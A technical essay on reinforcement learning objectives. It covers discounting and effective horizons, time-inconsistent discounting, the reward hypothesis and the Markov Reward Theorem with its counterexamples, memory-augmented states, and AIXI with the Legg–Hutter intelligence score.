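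*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats the discount factor as part of the objective, but engineers also use it as a training setting. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the factor should ideally come from the task, but neural networks generally learn more stably with a lower one, even when the task has no discounting. The discount factor in a training program may therefore be a poor guide to how much its designer cares about the future.

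### Infinite totals and the effective horizon

If an agent might live forever, adding up its rewards without discounting can fail to rank its policies. One point per step and 100 points per step both add up to infinity, and so do the rewards from every policy Sam could follow. Undiscounted totals still work if every policy eventually brings the agent to a final state with no further reward, quickly enough for the expected total to be finite.

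The long-run average is higher for 100 points per step than for 1, but rewards that arrive only for a while don't change it. A million points followed by 1 point per step forever has the same average as 1 point per step from the start, and Option B has the same average as receiving nothing. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a refinement that breaks such ties by comparing the extra reward gained early on.

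Discounting keeps the total finite, at no more than 1/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. The number 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, is also the expected length of a life in which each step has a probability of 1 − γ of being the last. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a discount factor γ of 0.95 with steps of a tenth of a second, which makes the horizon 20 steps, or two seconds. Halving the step length without changing the factor shortens the horizon to one second. Keeping it at two seconds requires a factor of about 0.975.

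Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With a discount factor of 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps, but those steps carry only about 65 per cent of the total weight, and it takes 44 steps to reach 99 per cent. Some authors therefore define the horizon by the share of weight it must contain. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the reader choose the share, while *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses half, which takes about 7 steps with a factor of 0.9.

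Sam's best policy also depends on the horizon. Partying when healthy and relaxing when sick gives an average reward of 6.25 per weekend, because Sam is healthy 62.5 per cent of the time. Always relaxing keeps Sam healthy 91 per cent of the time and averages 6.36. With γ = 0.8, an effective horizon of five weekends, partying when healthy was better. By the Bellman equation, always relaxing becomes better once γ exceeds 30/31, which corresponds to a horizon of 31 weekends.

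Designers don't always want a long horizon. In one of Murphy's examples, an agent in a corridor earns a single point for reaching the goal. With no discounting, every move has a value of 1, because the agent can always reach the goal later, so it has no reason to hurry. With a discount factor of 0, moves have no value until the agent is next to the goal. With a factor of 0.9, the agent takes the shortest path. By contrast, *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) uses the long-run average for an agent whose task is to visit as many different states as possible, including those beyond any discounted horizon.

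### Discounting that makes an agent reverse its plans

Multiplying a reward by the same factor for each step of delay is called exponential, or geometric, discounting. People often discount differently. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days would rather take the $100 than wait another day for the $110. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), can produce this pattern. With k = 1 and steps of a day, a delay from today to tomorrow halves the weight, but a delay from day 30 to day 31 reduces it by only about 3 per cent.

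Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show how such an agent can make a plan and then abandon it at a loss. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits a step later 30. Going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the agent buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home and ends with a total reward of −1.

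An exponential discounter never buys the membership planning to exercise and then decides not to. At the start it values the plan at −1 − 16γ + 30γ², which is positive only if γ(30γ − 16) is greater than 1. In that case the value of exercising once the agent has the membership, 30γ − 16, is also positive.

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that only exponential discounting avoids reversals in general. To avoid them, an agent must keep the relative weight of two future steps the same as they approach. The weight at a delay of t + 1 must therefore be the same fraction of the weight at a delay of t for every t. This argument supports exponential discounting but not any particular discount factor. Paul Samuelson, who introduced exponential discounting in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary, according to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019). Some axioms about preferences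 between sequences of outcomes also imply exponential discounting.

Strotz's result assumes that weights depend only on the delay. If they can also depend on the agent's age, Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is safe from reversals exactly when the weights of future dates stay in the same proportion to one another throughout its life. An agent that counts every reward up to step 1,000 equally and ignores everything afterwards meets this condition. So does an agent that gives the reward at step n a weight of 1/n². At age 10, about half of its remaining weight falls in the next 10 steps, and at age 1,000, about half falls in the next 1,000, so it becomes more far-sighted as it gets older.

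An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead does not meet the condition. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single payment at any step, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. An agent that considers only the current step and the next one always sees a larger payment one step away, so it waits forever and receives nothing. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 plans to collect at step 3 and does so. Game-playing programs often look ahead a fixed number of moves, but Lattimore and Hutter think they rarely have this problem, presumably because few games reward endless delay. They also prove that small departures from consistent discounting, such as rounding errors, can cause only small losses.

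An agent that knows it will reverse its plans has no single right policy. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) distinguishes three responses, which lead to different outcomes in the gym example. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home, which is worth −1 as valued from the start. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never buys the membership, which is worth 0. A pre-committed agent finds a way to force its later self to exercise, and so completes the full plan, which is worth 1.

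### Why past reward makes no difference

A lifetime total includes rewards the agent has already received, but these cannot affect its choice. Suppose it has collected 100 points and can expect either 5 or 8 more. The lifetime totals are 105 and 108, and the agent chooses the second option whether or not it counts the first 100. Discounting exponentially from birth instead of from the present multiplies all future rewards by the same number, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

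Turkia (2008), in *A computational model of affects*, claims that maximising expected future utility differs from maximising expected lifetime utility. On this account an agent maximises future utility, because one that maximised lifetime utility would die as soon as it expected its future utility to be negative. But an agent that maximised future utility would also choose to die. Suppose an agent has 100 points, expects to lose 5 if it lives, and would get nothing further if it died. Living would give it 95 points instead of 100 over its whole life, and −5 instead of 0 over its future.

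The same reasoning applies to training. One family of methods makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that accompanied it. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a tutorial, proves that rewards obtained before an action contribute nothing to this adjustment on average. Including them only adds noise, so the action should get no credit for them.

Past rewards can still matter as evidence about what will happen next. They would also matter if the agent's utility weren't the sum of its rewards. Suppose its utility is the square root of that sum, and it can choose between 4 points for certain and an even chance of 10 points or nothing. With no points so far, it takes the 4. With 100 points already, it gambles, because the average of √110 and √100 is slightly more than √104.

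### When actions affect the length of life

So far the agent's choices have not changed how long it lives. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber removes this restriction. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006*, describes an agent with a single life of T steps, where T may be unknown. At step t it maximises

u(t) = E[ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) ], given its history up to step t.

Because T is inside the expectation, the agent accounts for how its actions change its remaining lifespan. It needs no separate desire to survive if it has sensible beliefs about what could end its life.

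Suppose a machine can run fast or slowly. Running fast earns 1 point per step, with a 10 per cent chance of breaking down for good after each step. Running slowly earns 0.8 points per step, with a 5 per cent chance of breaking down. On average, the machine lasts 10 steps and earns 10 points if it runs fast, and lasts 20 steps and earns 16 points if it runs slowly. A machine that maximises lifetime reward therefore runs slowly, earning less at each step because it lasts longer.

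A 10 per cent chance of breaking down weights future rewards exactly as a discount factor of 0.9 does, so option A would again be worth 10 and option B 7.75. But the designer fixes the discount factor, while the machine can change its chance of breaking down. If the designer adds a discount factor on top of the risk, survival is worth less to the machine, and it chooses the fast setting if that factor is below about 0.87. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) mentions reward per time interval as another possible objective. By that measure the fast setting scores 1 and the slow one 0.8, so the machine has no reason to live longer.

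The zero point of the reward scale now matters too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities have no natural zero, and adding a constant to every reward also changes no choices when every policy gives the same length of life. But if we subtract 2 points from every reward the machine receives while it is working, running fast has an expected total of −10 and running slowly −24, so the machine now prefers the shorter life.

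In Singh and colleagues' example, every reward is zero or negative. If their program could shut itself down permanently and stop receiving rewards, it would get the highest possible total by doing so at once, leaving everyone waiting. Adding 600 points to every step would make every reward positive, since the worst possible penalty is 503. The program would then have an incentive to stay on for as long as possible.

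## Which goals can be written as a sum of rewards

The lift designer in Singh, Norvig and Cohn's example wanted short waits and low energy use, and combined the two into one number per step. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that something like this is always possible. His reward hypothesis is that we can understand any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. If he is right, a designer can adopt the lifetime reward model without giving up any goal.

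In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and all its abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Their claim is about why abilities arise, whereas the reward hypothesis is about which goals can be written as rewards, and either could be true without the other. Bowling and colleagues connect the reward hypothesis to AI through the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that definition and the reward hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

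### What counts as expressing a goal

The hypothesis is easy to confirm if a goal is just one desired policy. For a policy that depends only on the current state and never randomises, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a reward of 1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for each that does not. But a designer who can write this reward already knows what to do in every state, so the agent has nothing left to work out.

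Naming the best policy also leaves the others unranked. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook that contains a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, walking into the fire and standing still forever are both failures, though most designers would much prefer that the agent stand still. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones that training might produce, because learning programs rarely find the optimal policy in a complex environment. Most of the failures below arise under this stricter standard.

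### Paying the change in utility

Suppose an agent's preferences between lotteries over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, so that every history h has a utility u(h). We can turn this utility into rewards by paying the agent, at each step, the amount by which the step changes the utility:

reward for step t after history h = u(h·t) − u(h),

where t stands for the step itself, not its number, and h·t is the history h followed by t. When we add up these rewards, everything cancels except the final utility minus the initial one. Maximising the expected sum is therefore the same as maximising expected utility.

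For example, suppose an agent should always walk in the same direction, whichever it picks. A walk has a utility of 1 if it has no turns and 0 otherwise, and standing at the start has a utility of 0. An agent that goes north, north and then east passes through utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so its rewards are 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 0, the utility of the whole walk.

The reward for a step east depends on the earlier steps. It is 1 at the start, 0 after other steps east and −1 after steps north. In general, computing such a reward requires a complete memory of the past, and Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to do it. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. It is harder to determine which goals can be expressed with a Markov reward.

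### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues answer this question with a fifth axiom. They treat a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. These preferences do not depend on the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the lottery over its histories so far ranks at least as high as the other's. Similarly, it earns at least as much reward if, from some step onwards, its expected total so far is at least as high. This definition covers discounted totals and can also rank endless lives by their average reward.

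The fifth axiom is temporal indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with step t placed before every history in it. For each step t there must be a discount γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for all lotteries A and B

1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A.

Let t be an hour in a queue, A a good film and B a dull one. If γ(t) = 1, both sides are fair coin flips. On the left, heads means queueing for the good film and tails means seeing the dull one immediately. On the right, heads means queueing for the dull film and tails means seeing the good one immediately. An agent that is indifferent between the two sides does not care which film the queue delays.

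An agent with γ(t) = 0.5 would rather have the dull film delayed than the good one. If the good film is worth 10, the dull one 4 and the queue −1, queueing for the good film is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and queueing for the dull one is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. With a fair coin, the left side is worth (4 + 4)/2 = 4 and the right side (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. With the axiom's probabilities of 2/3 for queueing and 1/3 for not queueing, both sides are worth 4. The queue halves the gap between the films, from 6 to 3, and the axiom requires t to shrink the gap between any two futures by the same factor.

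The theorem follows quickly. Let A be a single history h and let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. Comparing the expected utilities of the two sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). If we write r(t) for u(t), the utility of the step on its own, this becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ represent it in this way. They also formalised the proof in Lean. The equation has the same form as Bellman's. Applied to three steps, it gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). The preferences determine the rewards except for their unit, because the empty history sets their zero point.

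The preferences also determine the discount, so the designer cannot choose it separately. If taking a step once is worth 10 and taking it twice in a row is worth 19, the step's discount must be 0.9, because 19 = 10 + 0.9 × 10. Bowling and colleagues use this calculation in an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from comparisons between lotteries.

### Discounts that vary from step to step

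Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that a single discount factor is too restrictive. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but never climb back up. Pitis assigns utilities to the three paths and to four routes that change level. These utilities look reasonable, but no three-state Markov decision process with a fixed discount factor fits them all. With a factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit five of the seven routes give the other two the wrong utilities and reverse their order.

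Pitis added three axioms to the usual four. Under one of them, dynamic consistency, an agent ranks its plans for the next choice the same way before and after taking the current action. Together, the seven axioms imply a reward and a discount for each state-action pair. A discount may exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less. Pitis also proved that for any fixed discount factor below 1, there is a Markov reward that gives the best policy its correct value. But this reward may rank the other policies wrongly, which matters for an agent that never finds the best one.

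Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed only one extra axiom, memorylessness, under which an agent in a given state ranks possible futures the same way however it got there. This yields a reward for each step and a positive number, the discount, that multiplies everything after it. A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, additivity. Bowling and colleagues later showed that another axiom, temporal indifference, is equivalent to memorylessness if discounts may exceed 1, and to additivity if every discount equals 1.

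An even stronger axiom applies when only the final result matters, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics or figure skating. Each state then has a number, and the total reward is the final state's number minus the initial state's.

### Goals that belong to the designer

So far the goal has concerned the agent's own observations and actions, but a designer may care about things the agent cannot see. For example, the vacuum cleaner observes only its current square, while its designer wants both squares to be clean.

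Bowling and colleagues therefore restate the theorem for histories of the designer's observations. If the designer's preferences over these histories satisfy the five axioms, there is a reward that depends only on the designer's latest observation. The designer applies the discounts and sends the resulting numbers to the agent, which only has to add them up. The agent may be unable to work out from its own observations why it received a particular number.

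### Two counterexamples

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to perform a task. Alice can specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. Abel and colleagues find that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

In one case there are two states, left and right. Bob starts on the left, and action 2 keeps him there. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and would take action 1 on the right. But a policy that takes action 2 in both states produces the same history, because Bob never reaches the right, so it earns the same reward. According to Bowling and colleagues, this task violates their assumption that preferences between policies depend only on the histories those policies produce, rather than any of their axioms.

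The other case has the same structure as wanting fish at exactly one of two daily meals. Suppose fish earns a at lunch and c at dinner, while meat earns b at lunch and d at dinner. The acceptable policies earn a + d and b + c, and the unacceptable ones earn a + c (fish twice) and b + d (meat twice). Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so the two acceptable policies can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. If the acceptable policies tie for best, the unacceptable ones must tie with them.

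The task of eating fish at one meal and meat at the other violates temporal indifference, because meat is the better dinner after fish at lunch, and fish is better after meat. Under the axiom, an earlier step may shrink the gap in value between two dinners, but it can't reverse their order. For a similar reason, the goal of always walking in the same direction can't be written as a sum of rewards when the state includes only the agent's position on a grid.

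Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all, and they could express a smaller share when the acceptable policies were less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, for a given task and environment, either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

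### Keeping one total above a limit

Engineers often want to maximise one quantity while keeping another within bounds. Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal can violate independence and continuity. For example, a delivery van might have the goal of earning as much as possible while keeping its expected energy balance at or above zero. Any plan that meets this limit ranks above any plan that does not.

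| Plan | Expected profit | Expected energy balance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

The van's owner prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. If each is mixed with an equal chance of C, the mixture of A and C has a profit of 2 and a balance of 2, and the mixture of B and C has a profit of 5 and a balance of 1. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the owner now prefers the one with B, which has the higher profit. Under independence, mixing both options with C should not have changed the owner's preference.

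A ranks above D and D above B, so continuity requires some mixture of A and B to be exactly as good as D. No mixture is, because any chance of B, however small, makes the expected balance negative, which puts the mixture below D. With no chance of B, the mixture is A, which is better than D.

A goal like this can also require a random policy. If only B and C are available, the van does best by choosing B with probability 2/3, which gives an expected profit of about 6.7 and a balance of zero. No sum of rewards could make this mixture better than both B and C, because its expected total reward must lie between theirs.

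A defender of independence can reply that the goal makes the van reverse its plans. Suppose the van takes plan C if a coin lands heads, and chooses between A and B if it lands tails. Before the toss, it plans to choose B, because the expected surplus from C covers B's deficit. After tails there will be no surplus, and if the van applies the limit afresh, it switches to A. It could stick with B if it kept judging the whole plan, as Buchak's agent does, but it would be relying on energy from a branch that did not happen. Relying on C's surplus makes more sense for a large fleet, in which about half the vans take plan C and share their surplus.

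Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that animals have constrained goals of this kind, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. They accept that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, but in their view a drive with lethal limits has to be satisfied rather than maximised. However, the violation of independence comes from a limit on an average, and lethal limits apply to each individual life. A forager that dies when its reserves run out doesn't pose this problem for a reward function, because death ends its rewards.

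### Risk and memory

Designers may also want to penalise unpredictable results. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 point with equal probability, then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. Its score is its average total minus four times the variance of the total. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, so the average is 1.5, the variance is 0.25 and the score is 0.5. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1 and its score is 1. To follow this better policy, the agent must remember its first reward, even though its options are the same either way.

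For any Markov reward, at least one best policy depends only on the current state, so no Markov reward can make this policy the only best one. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to temporal indifference and propose adding the first reward to the state, which supplies the missing memory. But the variance penalty also violates independence. A certain total of 2 scores higher than a certain total of 1, but if we mix each with an equal chance of a total of 1, the scores become 0.5 and 1, and the order reverses. With the larger state, a reward can therefore make the right policy optimal, but no reward can reproduce the variance score's ranking of all lotteries.

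Ordinary risk aversion is easier to handle. An agent whose utility is the square root of its total reward needs to know its current total before deciding whether to gamble, but its preferences satisfy independence, so a sum of rewards can represent them if the state records enough of the past. Skalse and Abate prove that this memory is necessary. Their result concerns two Markov rewards over the same states, with the same fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. If the two totals rank all endless sequences of states and actions identically, they differ only in their zero and unit. Taking the square root changes more than that, so no other Markov reward over the same states can represent the agent's utility.

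The proof covers every conceivable sequence, including those that a particular environment rules out. Skalse and Abate point out an exception for environments that branch like a tree and stop at the ends of the branches. Only one path leads to each end state, so the end state identifies the path, and a designer who knows the environment can set the reward there to match the path's utility.

### Several objectives at once

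One attraction of rewards is that we can combine goals by adding numbers, which is easier than combining behaviours. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a rat that can reach a big cheese by way of a small blue one or a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may take the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones, whereas a rat that wanted all three would detour to each small one.

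But Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule for trading off several Markov rewards only if the rule ranks policies in the same way as a weighted sum of those rewards. This excludes many natural rules. For example, a robot caring for two patients might aim to maximise the smaller of their expected benefits, and so prefer benefits of 5 and 5 to 8 and 2 or to 2 and 8. No weighted sum gives this ranking, because all three options have the same sum if the weights are equal, and one of the lopsided options has the largest sum if they aren't.

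Except in special cases, the same result excludes counting how many targets a policy meets, maximising one reward subject to a minimum for another, and ranking rewards by strict priority. It resembles John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A designer who combines a taxi's safety, punctuality and energy use into one reward therefore sets fixed rates of exchange between them.

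### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also describe modal tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does.

In a single environment, a designer can express this with an ordinary reward. If a door in a house locks behind the robot, the designer can deduct points for going through it. But the same deduction would be wrong in a house where the door opens from both sides. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward works in every environment, unless the modal part of the task makes no difference to how policies rank. The designer would have to list the dangerous states for each new building, although reinforcement learning is meant to let agents cope with unfamiliar ones.

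Such an instruction is not a goal under Bowling and colleagues' assumptions, which define goals by histories without reference to the environment. Going through the door could produce the same observations and actions in both houses. The instruction can still be useful in practice, because an agent trained in an imperfect simulation may be safer if it avoids states from which an accident is possible, not just those where the simulation shows one.

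### Enlarging the state

The usual reply to many of these failures is that the state contained too little information. If Bob's state at dinner includes what he had for lunch, a designer can give 1 point for meat after fish and for fish after meat. Pitis gives a general construction in which two histories belong to the same new state if they end in the same original state and the agent ranks all future policies the same way after each. At dinner, this leaves two states, one for each lunch. In other problems there may be uncountably many, even if the original environment had only a few.

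When utility is a function of total reward, the state only needs to record the running total. *Highly Incremental* (2026) includes this total in the state and sets the reward at each step to the change in the function. If the function is the square root, an agent whose total rises from 0 to 4 and then to 9 receives rewards of 2 and then 1, which add up to √9. This is the change-in-utility reward described earlier, with the running total replacing the whole history.

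A reward machine provides another kind of memory. It has a finite number of internal states, moves between them as events occur, and gives a reward that depends on its current state. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent that reaches a marketplace receives a reward of 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. It gets nothing if it does things in the wrong order or steps on a trap. Once the machine's state is part of the agent's state, standard learning methods apply again.

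*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to discounted rewards. The agent keeps a "stock". At each step it adds the latest reward to the stock and divides the total by the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 9 contributes 10 to the stock at the next step. The division adjusts for the fact that later rewards count for less when viewed from the start. With the stock in the state, policies that depend only on the current state can be optimal for many more goals, including keeping several quantities near a target and maximising the average of the worst outcomes. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores, depending on its initial stock.

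Their method tracks the whole distribution of possible totals, whereas ordinary value iteration tracks only the average. They prove that ordinary value iteration cannot handle all the same goals, even when the state includes the stock. Extra memory fixes failures of temporal indifference, but it does not help with the van's limit on average energy use, because that limit violates independence, which already concerns lotteries over complete histories.

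If the state contains the entire past, any utility over histories can be written as a sum of Markov rewards, so the hypothesis becomes true but uninformative. The agent may also never visit the same state twice, which makes learning from experience much harder. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason to study Markov rewards.

Another option is to keep several rewards separate. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards can single out that set. In the meals example, one reward could count fish and another could count meat, and the agent would need at least one of each. Bowling and colleagues note that this extra power comes from giving up at least one of the axioms.

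Logical languages can also express some goals that Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, for example, can express conditions such as "eventually reach the charger and never enter the stairwell". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a ranking of policies in a two-state environment that both this logic and reward machines can express but Markov rewards cannot. It also gives a ranking that Markov rewards can express but the logic cannot, so replacing rewards with logic would make some goals impossible to express.

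### Values that cannot be ranked

One can also deny that a goal that violates the axioms is rational. Bowling and colleagues take roughly this position on Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. They distinguish people's goals from how they behave in pursuing them, and their theorem covers only goals that someone can state rationally. This is a reasonable answer to the Allais choices if those are mistakes, but it is less convincing when the person has thought carefully about the goal and still rejects an axiom.

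In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) challenge completeness, the assumption that any two options can be compared. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. There might likewise be no common scale for comparing happiness with justice, or a walk on the beach with a breakfast. A reward function gives every policy a number, so any two policies either tie exactly or one is better. A tiny bonus for one policy would break a tie, but it may not help someone who can't compare justice with happiness choose between them.

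Hamidi and Deacon give a biological version of the objection. Evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. But neither organism has to choose which to be, so the example does not show that any agent has incomplete preferences. Chang's cases are stronger because people do have to choose between the values in them.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want designers to know which goals they exclude by writing a reward function, and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they do not propose abandoning rewards. In their later paper, Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words of a language and preferences to their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions express the same goal if they produce the same preferences. They also stress that the Markov Reward Theorem depends on how Bowling and colleagues connect preferences over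 policies to preferences over histories, and that researchers have barely explored other ways of connecting them.

A designer who considers two values incomparable could give the agent a separate reward for each. When the values conflict, however, the agent still has to act, and the rewards alone do not determine which action it takes.

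## The ideal reward maximiser and agents with limited computation

Sam knew the chance of falling ill after a party, but an agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn such probabilities while it acts. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an agent that maximises lifetime reward while assuming only that some computer program could simulate its environment. AIXI needs unlimited computation, so no machine can run it, but theorists use it to work out what reward maximisation would lead to without computational limits.

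### AIXI

AIXI begins with every program that could be producing its experience. It gives each one a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Ray Solomonoff proposed these weights in 1964 for predicting sequences, as a mathematical version of the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to include actions and rewards.

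Write aₜ for the agent's action at step t, eₜ for what it receives in return (an observation and a reward rₜ), and m for the last step of its life. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give definitions that combine into this rule for the next action:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] · Σ(p) 2^(−ℓ(p)).

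The parentheses after each symbol show what it ranges over, and ℓ(p) is the length of program p. The last sum covers every program that outputs e₁, …, eₘ when it receives the actions a₁, …, aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the weight of one possible future. Because the past is fixed, any program that would have produced a different past drops out of this sum, which is how AIXI learns. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of life. The remaining symbols alternate between averaging over what the environment might return and choosing the best action in reply. This is the same backward calculation that solved Sam's problem, but over whole histories instead of two states.

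Suppose only two programs still fit the agent's experience, and the first is two bits shorter. It then has four times the weight of the second, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has one step left. Action a gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and action b gives 0.7 in the first and 1 in the second.

a: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80

b: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76

AIXI chooses a. If the reward is 0, only the second program remains consistent with the agent's observations, and the agent would switch to b if it had another step.

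AIXI has no separate drive to explore. It tries an uncertain action only when doing so maximises expected total reward. Suppose action a gives a reward of 0.7 in both environments, while b gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second, which has probability 0.2. With one step left, a is better, since its expected reward is 0.7 and b's is 0.2. With ten steps left, always choosing a gives a total of 7. Trying b once and then repeating whichever action is better gives an expected total of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.7 = 7.04, so AIXI tries b. With nine steps left, the same plan gives 6.28 and always choosing a gives 6.3, so AIXI chooses a.

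AIXI's formula does not require the environment to have Markov states or keep the same rules over time, but the designer must choose the rewards and either a lifespan or a way of discounting future rewards. Computing the formula exactly would also require determining which programs will ever produce another output, and no algorithm can do that for all programs. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that algorithms can approximate AIXI ever more closely, but brute-force algorithms need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to keep improving steadily.

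### The Legg–Hutter score

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned the definition into a number. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write the score of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over all computable environments ν,

where w(ν) is the environment's weight and V(π, ν) is the policy's expected discounted reward there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the two environments in the first example were the only ones, and life lasted one step, choosing a would score 0.80 and choosing b 0.76.

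AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, because the score is the weighted average that AIXI maximises. But it does not do best in every environment. An agent that always chose b would beat it in the second environment of the example. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent with the same prior beliefs could expect to do better, just as Russell and Norvig's pedestrian was rational to cross the road given what he believed at the time.

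Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, use the score as a scale for thinking about machines beyond human level. They place artificial general intelligence at roughly the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence is much further along the scale, and their example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. AIXI is at the end of the scale. They do not calculate a score for any actual system, and they say they are not using the measure literally.

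They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare it with a language model's architecture and training method, or give it the same training data before comparing it with the finished model. A more specialised algorithm might still outperform AIXI on a fixed set of tests. AIXI is certain to do better only as the tests broaden towards the full range of computable tasks.

### How a bad prior can ruin the agent

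A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the universal machine that runs it. The choice of machine matters little for prediction, because any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length. Changing machines therefore adds at most a constant to the bound on a predictor's errors. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee. Unlike a predictor, which observes the right answer whatever it guessed, an agent observes only the results of the actions it took.

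Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It includes an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation, an outcome they call "hell". If the agent gives this environment ten times the weight of the usual mixture, their shares are 10/11 and 1/11, so deviating can be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent will therefore follow the policy if doing so is worth more than 0.1.

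Experience can't correct the mistake, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until the agent deviates from the policy. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward for each correct prediction, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior averages one third of the possible reward, while an agent that guessed at random would average half.

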